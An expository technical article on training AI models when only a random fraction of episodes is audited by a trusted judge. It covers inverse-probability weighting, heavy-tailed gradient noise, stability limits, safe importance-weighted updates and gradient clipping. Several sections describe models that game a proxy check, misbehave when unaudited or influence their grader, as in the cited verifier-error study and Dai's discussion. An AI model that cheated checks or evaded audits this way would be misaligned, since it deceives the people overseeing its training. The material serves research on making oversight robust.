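# Heavy-tailed gradients from rarely checked, heavily upweighted training episodes

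## Why rarely checked episodes receive large weights

Training an AI model requires a score for each episode, or attempt at a task, but obtaining an accurate score every time is often impractical. An automatic test is quick but may pass wrong answers, and an expert who would catch them may need an hour for each one. Random auditing is a compromise in which every episode gets an automatic score and a trusted judge checks a small random share. To let the checked episodes represent the rest, the developer multiplies their influence on training by the inverse of the probability of a check. If the judge checks one episode in a hundred, each checked episode counts a hundred times. On average, the model receives the same update as if the judge had checked every episode, but the judge's contribution arrives in rare, very large pieces.

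Every episode gets a proxy reward, which is easy to compute but can be badly wrong. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small language model to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules. Their automatic check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. They also proved that nobody could have detected such a problem from the training record alone, because the prompts, answers and verdicts would have had the same distribution if every accepted answer had been right. Detecting it requires information from outside the record, which an audit can supply. An audit is a trusted check that gives an episode its true reward or label, and the audit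 rate, q, is the probability that an episode gets one.

### Training by random steps

The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent. A model's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its parameters θ. A loss function measures how badly the model did on an episode, and the gradient of the loss, g, is the direction in which a change of parameters raises the loss fastest. Training therefore steps the other way:

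new θ = old θ − η g

The learning rate, η, sets how far each step goes. Computing the gradient over all the data before every step would be slow, so the training program draws a small random batch of episodes and averages their gradients. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a standard analysis assumes this estimate is unbiased, meaning that repeated draws at the same parameters average to the full gradient, and that the noise around that average has bounded variance.

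Although a gradient estimated from one random data point is unbiased, even a very small step along it may raise the loss over the full dataset. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) therefore calls "descent" in "stochastic gradient descent" a bit of a misnomer.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, needs a further device, since a developer usually cannot differentiate the reward itself. A policy gradient makes sampled actions more likely in proportion to their reward. Stanford CS224R (2025), a course on deep reinforcement learning, writes it as the average of ∇log p(τ) · (r(τ) − b), where τ is an episode, p(τ) is the probability of that episode under the current model, r(τ) is its reward and b is a constant baseline such as the average reward. Subtracting b leaves the average unchanged and can reduce the noise. Much noise remains, even when every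 reward is exact. (A policy gradient points towards more reward, so training adds it; calling minus the reward a loss puts both cases in one notation.)

Many training programs also use clipping to guard against occasional huge gradients. If the length |g| of a gradient g exceeds a threshold λ, the program shrinks g to length λ and keeps its direction. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, a study of audits in language-model training, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) clipped at λ = 1 in both experimental settings.

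### Checking a random subset

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed random checks for systems that make far more decisions than people can review. In his essay *Human in counterfactual loop*, on the website Arbital, the system consults a person at each decision with a small probability, 0.001% in his example. Whether or not it consults the person, it acts on its own prediction of what they would say if asked. Christiano argued that the probability should stay above zero because overseers who never step in forget how to, and because the predictor needs some direct observations to learn from.

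Christiano recast the idea as ordinary supervised learning in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also on Arbital. People label a random subset of the cases the system handles, chosen after it has acted on them, and the system keeps learning from those labels while in use. As long as the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, he argued, "there can't be any noticeable difference between the training and test data", so a system that behaves well on the checked cases must also behave well on the others. He thought the full precaution excessive for most purposes and doubted that anyone would need a cryptographic random number generator to pick the cases, but it appealed to him because it would hold up in extreme cases.

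*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) explains the same scheme for a question-answering AI. The AI never stops learning, the episodes that train it are selected at random, and its answers have no influence on the labels it is trained on.

This guarantee rules out a system that misbehaves only when it isn't audited, provided nothing in the episode reveals the audit. A system that misbehaves everywhere still satisfies it. The guarantee is also about distributions, but a developer sees only a finite number of audits. If one episode in a hundred goes wrong, 299 audits in a row will still find no problems about 5% of the time. At q = 0.01, collecting 299 audits takes about 30,000 episodes.

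Dai listed problems that random selection leaves open. An AI of this kind may behave very badly, "possibly in a malign way", while it is still adjusting to new circumstances. Training may also produce a model that pursues something other than a low loss on the current episode, which alignment researchers call inner misalignment. Dai at first wrote that reward hacking, meaning the gaming of the score, cannot happen if a secure automatic program only compares the answer with an independent label. Alex Turner objected in the comments that the grader is a physical system which the AI might still find a way to influence, and Dai changed his mind. Random selection therefore cannot make an audit's judge trustworthy, and its trustworthiness has to be assumed or secured separately.

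Neither Christiano nor Dai applied a weight to the checked cases. In their schemes, every case has the same chance of selection and only the selected cases train the model. The algebra below shows that the weight is unnecessary under those two conditions.

### The weighted gradient

Let g be the gradient that an audit of an episode would give. Let A equal 1 with probability q and otherwise 0, drawn independently of g. The weighted estimator is

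(A/q) g

and the factor 1/q is the audit weight. With q = 0.01, an audited episode contributes 100g and an unaudited one contributes nothing.

This is unbiased because, for a given episode, the average over the random draw is q · (g/q) + (1 − q) · 0 = g. Averaging over episodes as well gives E[g], the gradient that full auditing would produce at the same parameters.

The audit weight is an example of inverse probability weighting. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (Thomas, Denault and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson on sampling from finite populations. Under this method, a respondent who had a one in a hundred chance of entering a survey counts as a hundred people. The audit weight is also a kind of importance weight, the general term for a factor that corrects for how often a sample was drawn.

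The price appears in the second moment, the average squared length. Since A² = A,

E|(A/q)g|² = (1/q²) · E[A] · E|g|² = E|g|²/q

so the average squared length goes up a hundredfold at q = 0.01. The variance is the second moment minus the squared length of the mean, E|g|²/q − |E[g]|². It is instructive to take a case in which all episodes have exactly the same gradient. Full auditing would then have no noise at all. Random auditing has a variance of (1/q − 1)|g|², or 99|g|², and all of it comes from the coin.

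Bakong, Massoulié and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Approximate Vector-Jacobian Products for Efficient Backpropagation*, met the same factor in a different problem. To save computation they randomly skip parts of the gradient calculation and divide what remains by the probability of keeping it. One of their schemes keeps or drops a whole sample, which is algebraically the audit estimator. They use a classical bound for stochastic gradient descent. After T steps, the smallest expected squared length of the true gradient met along the way is at most

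2(F₀ − F*)/(ηT) + βησ²

where F₀ is the loss at the start, F* the lowest possible loss, β a limit on how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move, and σ² the variance of the gradient estimate. Extra unbiased noise enters this bound only through σ². To reach a given accuracy with the best learning rate, the number of steps must grow in proportion to the variance.

The bound implies that auditing a smaller fraction of episodes need not take more of the judge's time overall. Suppose that single-episode gradients are much longer than their mean, as happens when they point in different directions. Auditing at q = 0.01 then multiplies the variance by about 100, so the best learning rate falls by a factor of 100 and the number of steps rises by the same factor. But each step uses only a hundredth of the audits, so the total number of audits hardly changes. The extra steps do require more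 unaudited episodes.

That conclusion holds only if the learning rate decreases and the update is proportional to the gradient. The learning rate must decrease because a weighted gradient that is right on average can still move the parameters far past the optimum in one step. Clipping shrinks the rare large gradients but not the small ones, which changes the average. Li and colleagues note that clipping and adaptive optimizers, which rescale each parameter's step by its past gradients, both break the guarantee for the parameter step even where it holds for the gradient.

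A small gradient is only a sign that training has reached a flat place, which need not be the minimum of the loss. Christiano addressed this problem in *Low-stakes alignment*, which considers training on an unbiased estimate of a perfect objective. If the loss is convex, so that it has a single valley, the total shortfall against an aligned model grows no faster than the square root of the number of decisions, so the average shortfall per decision goes to zero. Neural network losses are not convex, but Christiano gave a heuristic argument that a similar bound should hold for them, and said he would revise his view if experiments contradicted it.

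### When the weight can be dropped

Suppose that q is the same for every episode and only audited episodes train the model. For a batch of B episodes the step is

−η · (1/B) Σ (Aᵢ/q) gᵢ = −(η/q) · (1/B) Σ Aᵢ gᵢ

The right-hand side is plain training on the audited episodes, with no weights and a learning rate of η/q. For example, using a weight of 100 at a learning rate of 0.001 is the same as using no weight at a learning rate of 0.1, so a concern about large weights in this setting is really a concern about the learning rate. A better option is to save up audited episodes until they fill a batch and then train on them in the ordinary way, as in Christiano's scheme.

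The weight starts to matter when the update includes a term that does not depend on the audit. For example, developers often add a penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, and this penalty applies at full strength in every step. Without the factor of 100 on the audited gradients, the penalty is 100 times too strong relative to them. A larger learning rate does not fix this because it scales both.

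Large weights are also needed when a proxy reward trains the model on every episode and audits correct it. Suppose the proxy pushes the model towards a cheat with strength +1 and the true reward pushes with strength −1. The correction is the audit's gradient minus the proxy's, or −2. If one episode in a hundred is audited, an unweighted correction only lowers the average push from +1 to +0.98, and the model goes on learning to cheat. Multiplying the correction by 100 makes the audited episode push by 1 − 200 = −199, while the other 99 still push by +1 each, so the average is −1, as intended. Li and colleagues apply this rule to rewards. In one of their settings, a cheating answer that passes the proxy test earns 1.2, and they wanted it to earn −0.8 on average. At an audit rate of 0.28, a cheat that the audit catches must receive 1.2 − 2/0.28, or about −5.9. At an audit rate of 0.01, it would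 have to receive −198.8.

In the third case, the audit rate varies, for instance because the judge checks suspicious episodes more often. Let q(x) be the rate for an episode with features x. Without weights, the average gradient is E[q(x)g], which is biased towards the episodes that the judge checks more often. Dividing each checked episode's gradient by its audit rate removes this bias. *Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification* (2020) proves this by holding x fixed, averaging over the draw so that q(x) cancels, and then averaging over x. The proof requires q(x) to be above zero everywhere, because weighting can't make up for a kind of episode that the judge never checks. Moya and colleagues caution that weighting also doesn't correct systematic errors in the audit labels.

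Unequal weights also waste audits. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give an average as precise as the weighted ones do. Thomas and colleagues take the formula from the statistician Leslie Kish: (Σw)²/Σw², where w runs over the weights. If all audits carry a weight of 100, the formula returns the number of audits, so 1,600 episodes with 16 audits have an effective sample size of 16. Now take 10,000 episodes, half of them suspicious and audited at a rate of 0.5, the other half routine and audited at 0.01. The judge performs about 2,500 audits with a weight of 2 and about 50 with a weight of 100. The sum of the weights is 10,000 and the sum of their squares is 510,000, so the effective sample size is about 196. The 50 heavy audits dominate, and most of the judge's 2,550 checks add little to the precision of the overall average.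 (Kish's formula assumes that gradients are of similar size in both groups. Where the suspicious episodes have much larger gradients, the uneven scheme does better than this.)

### Sixteen episodes at a time

Batches are often so small that the average number of audits per batch is a poor guide to any particular batch. With an audit probability of q = 0.01 and 16 episodes, the expected number of audits is 0.16, and the chance of no audits is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. To isolate the effect of random auditing, suppose every episode has the same gradient g, so that a fully audited batch would always return exactly g.

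| Audits in the batch | Probability | Weighted batch gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 13.8% | 6.25 g |
| 2 | 1.04% | 12.5 g |
| 3 or more | 0.05% | 18.75 g or more |

The 6.25 is the weight of 100 divided by the batch size of 16. No batch returns the correct value g. About six in seven batches contain no information from the judge, and the rest return at least 6.25 times g. If training also uses a proxy reward, the proxy alone determines the gradient in the batches without judge information.

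Larger batches reduce the variation, but slowly. The standard deviation of the multiple in the last column is √(99/B), which is about 2.5 for a batch of 16 episodes and 0.6 for 256. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 9,900 episodes per batch. The problem is worse when failures are rare. If the model cheats in one episode out of a thousand, an audit catches a cheat on average once in 100,000 episodes, or once in 6,250 batches of 16. Until an audit catches one, the weighted gradients contain no information about the cheating.

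### In what sense the noise is heavy-tailed

Researchers call noise heavy-tailed when rare, very large values account for much of its variance. Audit noise fits that description. In the table, only about 1.1% of batches have two or more audits, but they account for a quarter of the average squared length.

A constant audit rate q never produces heavy-tailed noise in the strict sense, which means noise with some infinite moments. If gradients have length at most G, the weighted gradients have length at most G/q. Their k-th moment is E|g|ᵏ/qᵏ⁻¹, which is large for small q but finite. The second condition of the standard analysis therefore holds, and averages over enough audits are approximately normally distributed.

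Kurtosis, the fourth moment about the mean divided by the squared variance, measures how far the noise is from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The weight A/q has a kurtosis of 1/(q(1 − q)) − 3, which is about 98 at q = 0.01 and grows like 1/q as audits become rarer. Averaging over a batch of 16 divides the excess over 3 by 16, leaving a kurtosis of about 9. A developer who assumed normal noise when setting a learning rate or clipping threshold would see extreme steps far more often than expected.

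Infinite variance requires audit rates that vary and can come arbitrarily close to zero. The second moment is then E[|g|²/q(x)], and the average of 1/q(x) can diverge. Ma and Wang (2018) worked out when this happens in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*. They assume that the share of cases with a selection probability below t shrinks like t raised to the power γ − 1 as t approaches zero. If γ is above 2, very small probabilities are rare enough that the variance is finite and the weighted average is approximately normal in large samples. The borderline, γ = 2, corresponds to probabilities spread evenly near zero. If γ is below 2, the variance is infinite, the limiting distribution is not normal and need not be symmetric, and precision improves more slowly with sample size. At γ = 1.5 the error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so a hundred times as much data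 reduces it by a factor of 4.6, compared with 10 under the usual square-root rule.

Audit rates could fall into that range if a program based them on a suspicion score that approached zero for episodes that look harmless. Economists with such small probabilities in their data often trim, which means discarding the cases with the largest weights. *Heavy Tail Robust Estimation and Inference for Average Treatment Effects* (2024) develops a trimming method for cases where the variance is infinite. Trimming introduces a bias, and Ma and Wang show that even in large samples this bias may not become small relative to the remaining noise. Developers choose their own audit rates, so they can more easily keep the rates from getting too small. Li and colleagues varied the rate with the number of answers that passed the quick test, but never let it fall below 0.1 for any group of answers, which caps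 the weight at 10.

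## Online active learning: one large weight and the learning rate

A weighted update that is correct on average can still overshoot badly when an audit occurs. Researchers encountered this problem in active learning, where a program sees a stream of unlabelled examples and decides which labels to request. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008), the program requests each label with a probability P that depends on the example, and gives each labelled example a weight of 1/P. Requesting a label corresponds to an audit, P to the audit rate, and 1/P to the audit weight. An example without a label leaves the model unchanged.

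*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) showed that the error rate computed with these weights is an unbiased estimate of the true error rate. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) analyses the same weighting under the condition that P never falls below a fixed minimum.

We still need to decide how the model should learn from an example with a weight of, say, 100. The usual answer is to multiply the gradient by 100. *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates* (Karampatziakis and Langford, 2011) argues that this is a mistake when weights are large, and works out an alternative.

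### The average converges and the runs diverge

Suppose a model has one parameter, at signed distance e from its optimum, and every episode has the loss ½e², which has gradient e and curvature 1. The audit rate is q = 0.01 and the learning rate is η = 0.05. An unaudited episode does not change e. An audited episode has weight 1/q = 100, so it subtracts 0.05 · 100 · e = 5e, and e becomes −4e. The parameter is now on the other side of the optimum and four times as far away.

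The average multiplier is 0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · (−4) = 0.95, exactly what full auditing would give at this learning rate. The draws are independent, so after 1,000 steps the average error is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰ times the starting error, or about 5 × 10⁻²³. But a typical run has had ten audits by then, and the size of its error has grown by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million. No run gets closer to the optimum, because every step multiplies the size of the error by either 1 or 4. About one run in 23,000 has no audits in those 1,000 steps and stays where it started.

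The average is near zero because runs with an even number of audits end on one side of the optimum and runs with an odd number end on the other, so they cancel. Nobody could observe this cancellation in practice, because the standard deviation across runs is about 2 × 10³⁰ times the starting error. A simulation would need about 5 × 10⁶⁰ runs to reduce the standard error of the average to the size of the starting error.

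To find the learning rates that are safe, let the curvature be c and follow the squared error. An audited step multiplies e by 1 − ηc/q. Averaged over the random draw, the squared error therefore changes by a factor of

(1 − q) + q(1 − ηc/q)² = 1 − 2ηc + η²c²/q

which is below 1 exactly when

η < 2q/c

The average error shrinks under a much weaker condition, |1 − ηc| < 1, or η < 2/c. In the example, the learning rate limit is 2 for the average error and 0.02 for a single audited step, so a learning rate of 0.05 is one fortieth of the first limit but 2.5 times the second. The limits always differ by a factor of 1/q, because an audited step acts like an unweighted step with a learning rate of η/q, and ordinary gradient descent on a quadratic diverges above 2/c.

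Batches relax the limit. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, derived the exact threshold on the learning rate for stochastic gradient descent near a minimum, and proved that a smaller batch can never raise it. They also found that moderate batches already bring the threshold close to that of full gradient descent. With audits, what counts as moderate depends on how many audits the batch contains. For B episodes with equal curvature, the same calculation as above gives

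η < (2/c) / (1 + (1 − q)/(qB))

At q = 0.01 and c = 1, the limit is 0.28 for a batch of 16 episodes. For a batch of 256, which averages two or three audits, the limit is 1.44, still well below 2.

The average squared error is a strict measure of stability, because very rare runs can dominate it. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) contrasts mean-square stability, under which the average squared distance stays bounded, with Lyapunov stability, which concerns the average logarithm of the distance and describes a typical run. The two criteria nearly agree for most processes, but mean-square stability is far more sensitive to heavy tails. In the example they agree exactly, because only audited steps change the error and each of them multiplies it by the same number.

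The typical error and the average squared error can move in opposite directions when another term also updates the parameter between audits. If that term moves the parameter 5% of the way to the same optimum at every step, the error is multiplied by 0.95 at a step without an audit and by −4.05 at a step with one. After 1,000 steps and ten audits, a typical run's error has shrunk to about 10⁻¹⁶ of its starting value, while the average squared error has grown by a factor of about 10²⁴. Nearly all of that average comes from runs with around 155 audits, which practically never happen. A developer in this position could exceed the mean-square limit and usually still see the error shrink, though each audit would make the error about four times larger.

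### A hundred small steps in place of one large step

Karampatziakis and Langford started from the principle that an example with weight h should have the same effect as h copies, each with a weight of 1. Multiplying the gradient by h doesn't achieve this. A program that trained on h copies would recompute the gradient after every step, and the gradient would shrink as the prediction approached the label. Multiplication uses the starting gradient for the entire update, even where it is no longer accurate.

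In the quadratic example, 100 separate steps at η = 0.05 multiply the error by 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, while one step whose gradient is scaled by 100 multiplies the error by −4.

Updating on the copies one by one would be correct but slow. Another option is to keep each example with probability proportional to its weight and then train without weights, but this discards data. Karampatziakis and Langford instead calculated where the small steps would end up and moved there in a single update.

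Their derivation covers linear models, in which the prediction is p = w · x for parameters w and features x. For the squared loss ½(p − y)² with label y, the gradient is (p − y)x. Every step on this example moves w along the same direction, x, so it is enough to track the gap r = p − y. Now divide the weight h into very small pieces. A piece of size dh changes w by −ηrx dh, which changes the prediction, and hence the gap, by −η|x|²r dh. This gives the differential equation

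dr/dh = −η|x|² r

with the solution r(h) = r(0) · exp(−hη|x|²). An example of weight h therefore closes a fraction

1 − exp(−hη|x|²)

of the gap. When hη|x|² is small, this is close to hη|x|², the fraction that plain multiplication closes. When it is large, the fraction approaches 1 and never exceeds it, so the prediction cannot overshoot the label at any weight or learning rate. Karampatziakis and Langford call such an update safe. They call this particular one importance invariant, because an update of weight h has the same result as two successive updates of weight h/2.

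They also found closed formulas for several other losses. The hinge loss is zero once an example is on the right side of the boundary by a set margin, so the update moves the prediction up to the margin and stops there.

An older method, the implicit update, reaches a similar result by a different route. It chooses the new parameters w′ that minimize

½|w′ − w|² + hη · loss(w′)

so a large weight makes the loss on this example matter more, but there is no reason to move beyond the point where that loss is lowest. Setting the derivative to zero for squared loss gives w′ = w − hηr′x, where r′ is the gap after the step. The program thus uses the gradient at the destination, hence "implicit". Multiplying by x and solving for the new gap gives r′ = r/(1 + hη|x|²). This update is safe too, but it is not invariant. At h = 100, η = 0.05 and |x|² = 1, one update leaves a sixth of the gap, whereas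 two updates of weight 50 leave about a twelfth.

The table applies each method to the quadratic example. Its last column assumes 1,000 episodes with ten audits.

| Update on an audited episode | Multiplier of the error | Average multiplier per episode | Error after ten audits, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times 100 | −4 | 0.950 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 separate steps | 0.006 | 0.990 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
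| Invariant | 0.007 | 0.990 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| Implicit | 0.167 | 0.992 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Gradient clipping also limits how far one audit can move the model, and some methods lower the learning rate when a few weights dominate a batch. Neither approach accounts for where the loss on the audited example stops falling.

### The bias of a safe update

Safe updates don't guarantee a correct average. With full auditing, the average episode in the example closes 0.05 of the gap. With the invariant update, one episode in a hundred closes 0.993 of the gap and the rest close none of it, so the average is 0.0099. The implicit update averages 0.0083. No safe update could average more than 0.01 here, since an audited step can close at most the whole gap. Above a certain point, raising the learning rate or the weight has almost no effect.

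This bias is harmless when all episodes share the same optimum. The average update is too short but points in the right direction, and a typical run with the invariant update ends about as close to the optimum as a run with full auditing.

The bias becomes serious when episodes pull the model in different directions. In the earlier example, the judge audits the suspicious half of the episodes at a rate of 0.5 and the routine half at 0.01. If suspicious episodes pull a one-parameter model towards 1 and routine ones pull it towards 0, the model would settle around 0.5 under full auditing. With the invariant update at η = 0.05, a suspicious episode moves the model on average 0.5 · (1 − exp(−0.1)) = 0.048 of the way to its target, and a routine one moves it 0.01 · (1 − exp(−5)) = 0.010 of the way, so the model settles around 0.83. Without weights it would settle around 0.98, so the invariant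 update removes only part of the distortion caused by uneven auditing.

Plain multiplication has the opposite problem in this case. Its average settles at the correct value of 0.5, but a routine audit still multiplies the distance from 0 by −4, and the average squared error grows without limit.

A smaller learning rate fixes both problems. At η = 0.001 the invariant update settles around 0.51, and plain multiplication is stable. For small steps the invariant update falls short of the correct average by a fraction of about hη|x|²/2, so the bias is small only when η is well below 2q/|x|², the stability limit for plain multiplication. A developer who can find and tolerate such a learning rate gains little from a safe update. The safe update helps when the learning rate turns out to be too high, because the model then drifts to a somewhat wrong answer instead of diverging.

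### Four text datasets

Karampatziakis and Langford compared the updates on four text-classification datasets (rcv1, astro, spam and webspam). Each learner made a single pass through the training data. To decide whether to request a label, the program estimated how much weight the example would need for the opposite label to change the model's classification. This made the probability of a request proportional to the learning rate. As the learning rate fell during training, the weights grew at least as fast as the square root of the number of examples seen. Lowering the learning rate therefore didn't fix the problem with simply multiplying the gradient by the weight, because the size of that update depends on the learning rate times the weight, and that product stayed about the same.

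They tried 198 learning-rate schedules and ten settings for how readily the program requests labels, and kept the combinations with the best trade-off between test error and number of labels requested. They then divided the number of labels passive learning needs for a given accuracy by the number active learning needs, so a ratio above 1 means active learning saves labels. With plain multiplication, the ratios on the four datasets were 0.45, 0.54, 1.28 and 1.59, so on two of them active learning needed about twice as many labels as passive learning. With the invariant and implicit updates, active learning saved labels on all four datasets, with ratios from 1.82 to 7.56.

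This is good evidence that the form of the update matters when weights are large, since the comparison used each method's best settings. But the program used weights to correct for the selection of examples, and it also used an estimated weight to decide which labels to request. A better update may have helped with either the correction or the choice of labels.

A further experiment gave every example a weight of 1, to test sensitivity to the learning rate alone. With squared loss, 30.6% of schedules using the invariant update came within 0.001 of the best accuracy, compared with 3.1% using ordinary gradient descent. The corresponding figures were 33.7% and 3.9% for hinge loss. The advantage was smaller for logistic loss, at 10.9% compared with 5.0%.

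These shares depend heavily on which schedules were tested. The starting learning rates ran from 1/|x|² to 1,024/|x|² in powers of two. At 1/|x|², an ordinary gradient step on squared loss closes the whole gap, and above 2/|x|² it overshoots so far that the gap grows. Nine of the eleven starting values were above that limit, and for those, ordinary gradient descent needed the schedule's decay to bring the learning rate back below it. A grid with smaller starting values would probably have narrowed the difference.

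With each method's best schedule, accuracies were almost equal on rcv1 and astro. On webspam, ordinary gradient descent was more accurate for all four losses, by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. Karampatziakis and Langford suspected that the webspam test set had a different distribution from the training set, because their updates had the lower loss on the training data. When examples are unweighted, their updates help mostly by making the learning rate easier to choose.

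### What the 2023 analysis proves

The updates worked well enough to become part of the default optimizer in Vowpal Wabbit, a library for large-scale machine learning, but for years the theory supporting them was limited. The original paper proved only that, in restricted cases without weights, the invariant update is not much worse than ordinary gradient descent. *Implicit Interpretation of Importance Weight Aware Updates* (Chen and Orabona, 2023) proved a better bound on the invariant update's regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of a fixed set of parameters chosen for comparison.

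The usual analysis of gradient descent replaces each loss by its tangent line at the current parameters. This is pessimistic for a curved loss, which lies above its tangent. In *Generalized Implicit Follow-The-Regularized-Leader* (2023), Chen and Orabona let the learner replace the gradient g by another vector z. A function H measures the quality of the replacement, and whenever H(z) is below H(g), that round's contribution to the regret bound falls by the difference. The implicit update picks the z that minimizes H. The invariant update corresponds to the average of the gradients along its path of small steps, and Chen and Orabona showed that this average also satisfies H(z) ≤ H(g). In that sense the invariant update approximates the implicit one, and it often has an explicit formula when the exact implicit update needs a numerical search.

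Chen and Orabona's proof requires the first and third derivatives of the loss with respect to the prediction to have the same sign along the path, or the third derivative to be zero. Squared and exponential losses meet this condition. They also list the logistic loss, but its third derivative changes sign where the prediction crosses zero, so the condition fails for examples that the model currently misclassifies. The bound may still hold for those examples, but this proof doesn't establish it.

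They varied the initial learning rate from 0.001 to 1,000 in experiments on standard regression and classification datasets. Ordinary linearized updates were very sensitive to the rate, while the invariant update did well over a much wider range.

A regret bound also explains how a biased step can lead to the right place. Because each step's parameters are fixed before the audit draw, low regret on the weighted losses means, on average, low regret on the true ones. For gradient descent over T steps, the standard bound on regret per step is

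D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/(2q)

where D is the distance from the starting point to the comparison parameters and G is the largest length of an unweighted gradient. With η proportional to √(q/T), both terms go to zero, and the safe updates inherit the result wherever Chen and Orabona's inequality holds. At a constant η = 0.05 and q = 0.01, by contrast, the bound never falls below 2.5G², which is too weak to rule out a model that settles at 0.83 when it should settle at 0.5.

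*Step-Size Stability in Stochastic Optimization* (Schaipp, Gower and Taylor, 2026) explains the tolerance for high learning rates in similar terms. Its bound for convex losses includes a term for the harm done by large steps. This term grows in proportion to the learning rate for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, but for an implicit step it never exceeds the amount by which the loss on the current example could still fall. The bound also predicted the range of good learning rates for a ResNet, a deep image-recognition network, although the theory doesn't apply to it. The paper doesn't cover momentum or Adam, which most developers of large models use.

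### Beyond linear models

The closed formulas depend on linearity. In a linear model, an example's gradient always points along x, so only the length of the step is unknown. In a deep network, the direction changes as the parameters move, so the program has to compute the path step by step. At an audit rate of q = 0.01, taking 100 small steps on each audited episode requires an average of one gradient computation per episode, the same as ordinary training on every episode. But a long series of steps on one episode can change the model's behaviour on others.

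*Robust Implicit Backpropagation* (2018) describes the first use of implicit updates to train neural networks, and reports that they tolerated high learning rates better than standard training and generally performed better. In the same year, *Unbiased scalable softmax optimization* (2018) applied implicit updates to the very large gradients that arise when classifiers are trained by randomly sampling classes. This is close to the audit problem, since in both cases the gradient estimate is unbiased but causes difficulty because it is occasionally very large. The paper also introduced a method that needs less computation and has the same kind of stability.

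In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024) trained networks on one step of experience at a time, with no batch to average out a large gradient. One of their optimizers limits each parameter's change in any step to at most the learning rate. This limit prevents an audit of weight 100 from doing much damage, but it also prevents that audit from making up for 99 missing ones.

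In *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) came closer to the invariant update. To train a network that predicts future reward, they choose the step size that should remove a set fraction of the current prediction error, according to a linear approximation of the network. On three simulated robot tasks, the approximation was accurate enough that the actual change in the prediction was between 0.88 and 1.07 times the intended change in at least 98% of steps.

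Learning to choose actions is harder, because a policy has no label at which to stop. If an action's reward is negative, small steps can keep lowering its probability indefinitely. Sharifnassab and colleagues therefore aim to change the action's log-probability in proportion to its advantage divided by the average size of recent advantages. The advantage is how much better or worse than expected the action turned out. They note that rare, unusually large advantages can still cause large changes.

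Audit weights would produce advantages like these. Suppose one step in a hundred has an advantage of −100 and the others have 0. The average absolute advantage is 1, so at the paper's learning rate of 0.05 the intended change in log-probability is −5, and a single audit cuts the probability of the action by a factor of about 150. The paper's safeguard against outliers would not change this, because it limits errors to 20 times their root mean square, and that limit is 200 here.

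They also found a more troublesome form of the bias seen in the linear case. Their step size depends on the sampled action, so it can change the relative weights of the actions. An action with a higher advantage can then receive less reinforcement than a worse one if the better action's gradient has a larger norm. The method still performed well in their experiments, but they recommend looking for a step size that depends only on the state.

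## Click prediction: what gradient clipping does to large weights

Gradient clipping, which many training programs already use, limits the rare large updates that audit weights produce, so a single audit can't move the model far past the optimum. But it does this by removing most of the audit weight, while the proxy's small gradients pass through at full size.

An audited episode with gradient g and audit probability q contributes g/q. Clipping limits the length of this contribution to the threshold λ, so the episode's effective weight is the smaller of 1/q and λ/|g|. If |g| and λ are both 1, clipping reduces a weight of 100 to 1. It would also reduce a weight of 1,000 to 1 if the judge checked one episode in a thousand.

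Suppose the proxy reward pushes a parameter by −0.5 at every step and the true reward would push it by +0.5, so the correction is +1. At q = 0.01, 1% of steps are audited and the correction is multiplied by 100. An audited step then pushes by −0.5 + 100 = 99.5, the other 99% of steps push by −0.5, and the average is +0.5, as intended. Clipping at λ = 1 reduces the audited step's push to 1 and leaves the others at −0.5, so the average becomes −0.495 + 0.01 = −0.485, and the parameter moves in the wrong direction almost as fast as it would with no audits.

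Raising the clipping threshold λ helps slowly. For λ between 0.5 and 99.5, the average push is −0.495 + 0.01λ, so the model moves the right way only when λ exceeds 49.5. The average is correct only once λ reaches 99.5, at which point clipping no longer affects the audits. Below 0.5, clipping gives every step the same length, so the direction of training depends only on how many steps point each way, and 99 out of 100 point toward the proxy. A different learning rate changes none of this, because it multiplies both pushes.

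### One clip per episode or one per batch

With several episodes in a batch, a program can clip each episode's gradient before averaging, or average first and clip the result. In the example, clipping each episode gives an average push of −0.485 whatever the batch size. Clipping the batch average does less damage as batches grow, because the large corrections are already diluted when the program applies the threshold:

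| Episodes per batch | Chance of no audit | Average push, batch average clipped at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | −0.485 |
| 16 | 85% | −0.277 |
| 64 | 53% | +0.212 |
| 256 | 8% | +0.413 |

The sign changes at 41 episodes per batch. Even at 256, the push is still below the correct +0.5, because batches with four or more audits exceed the threshold.

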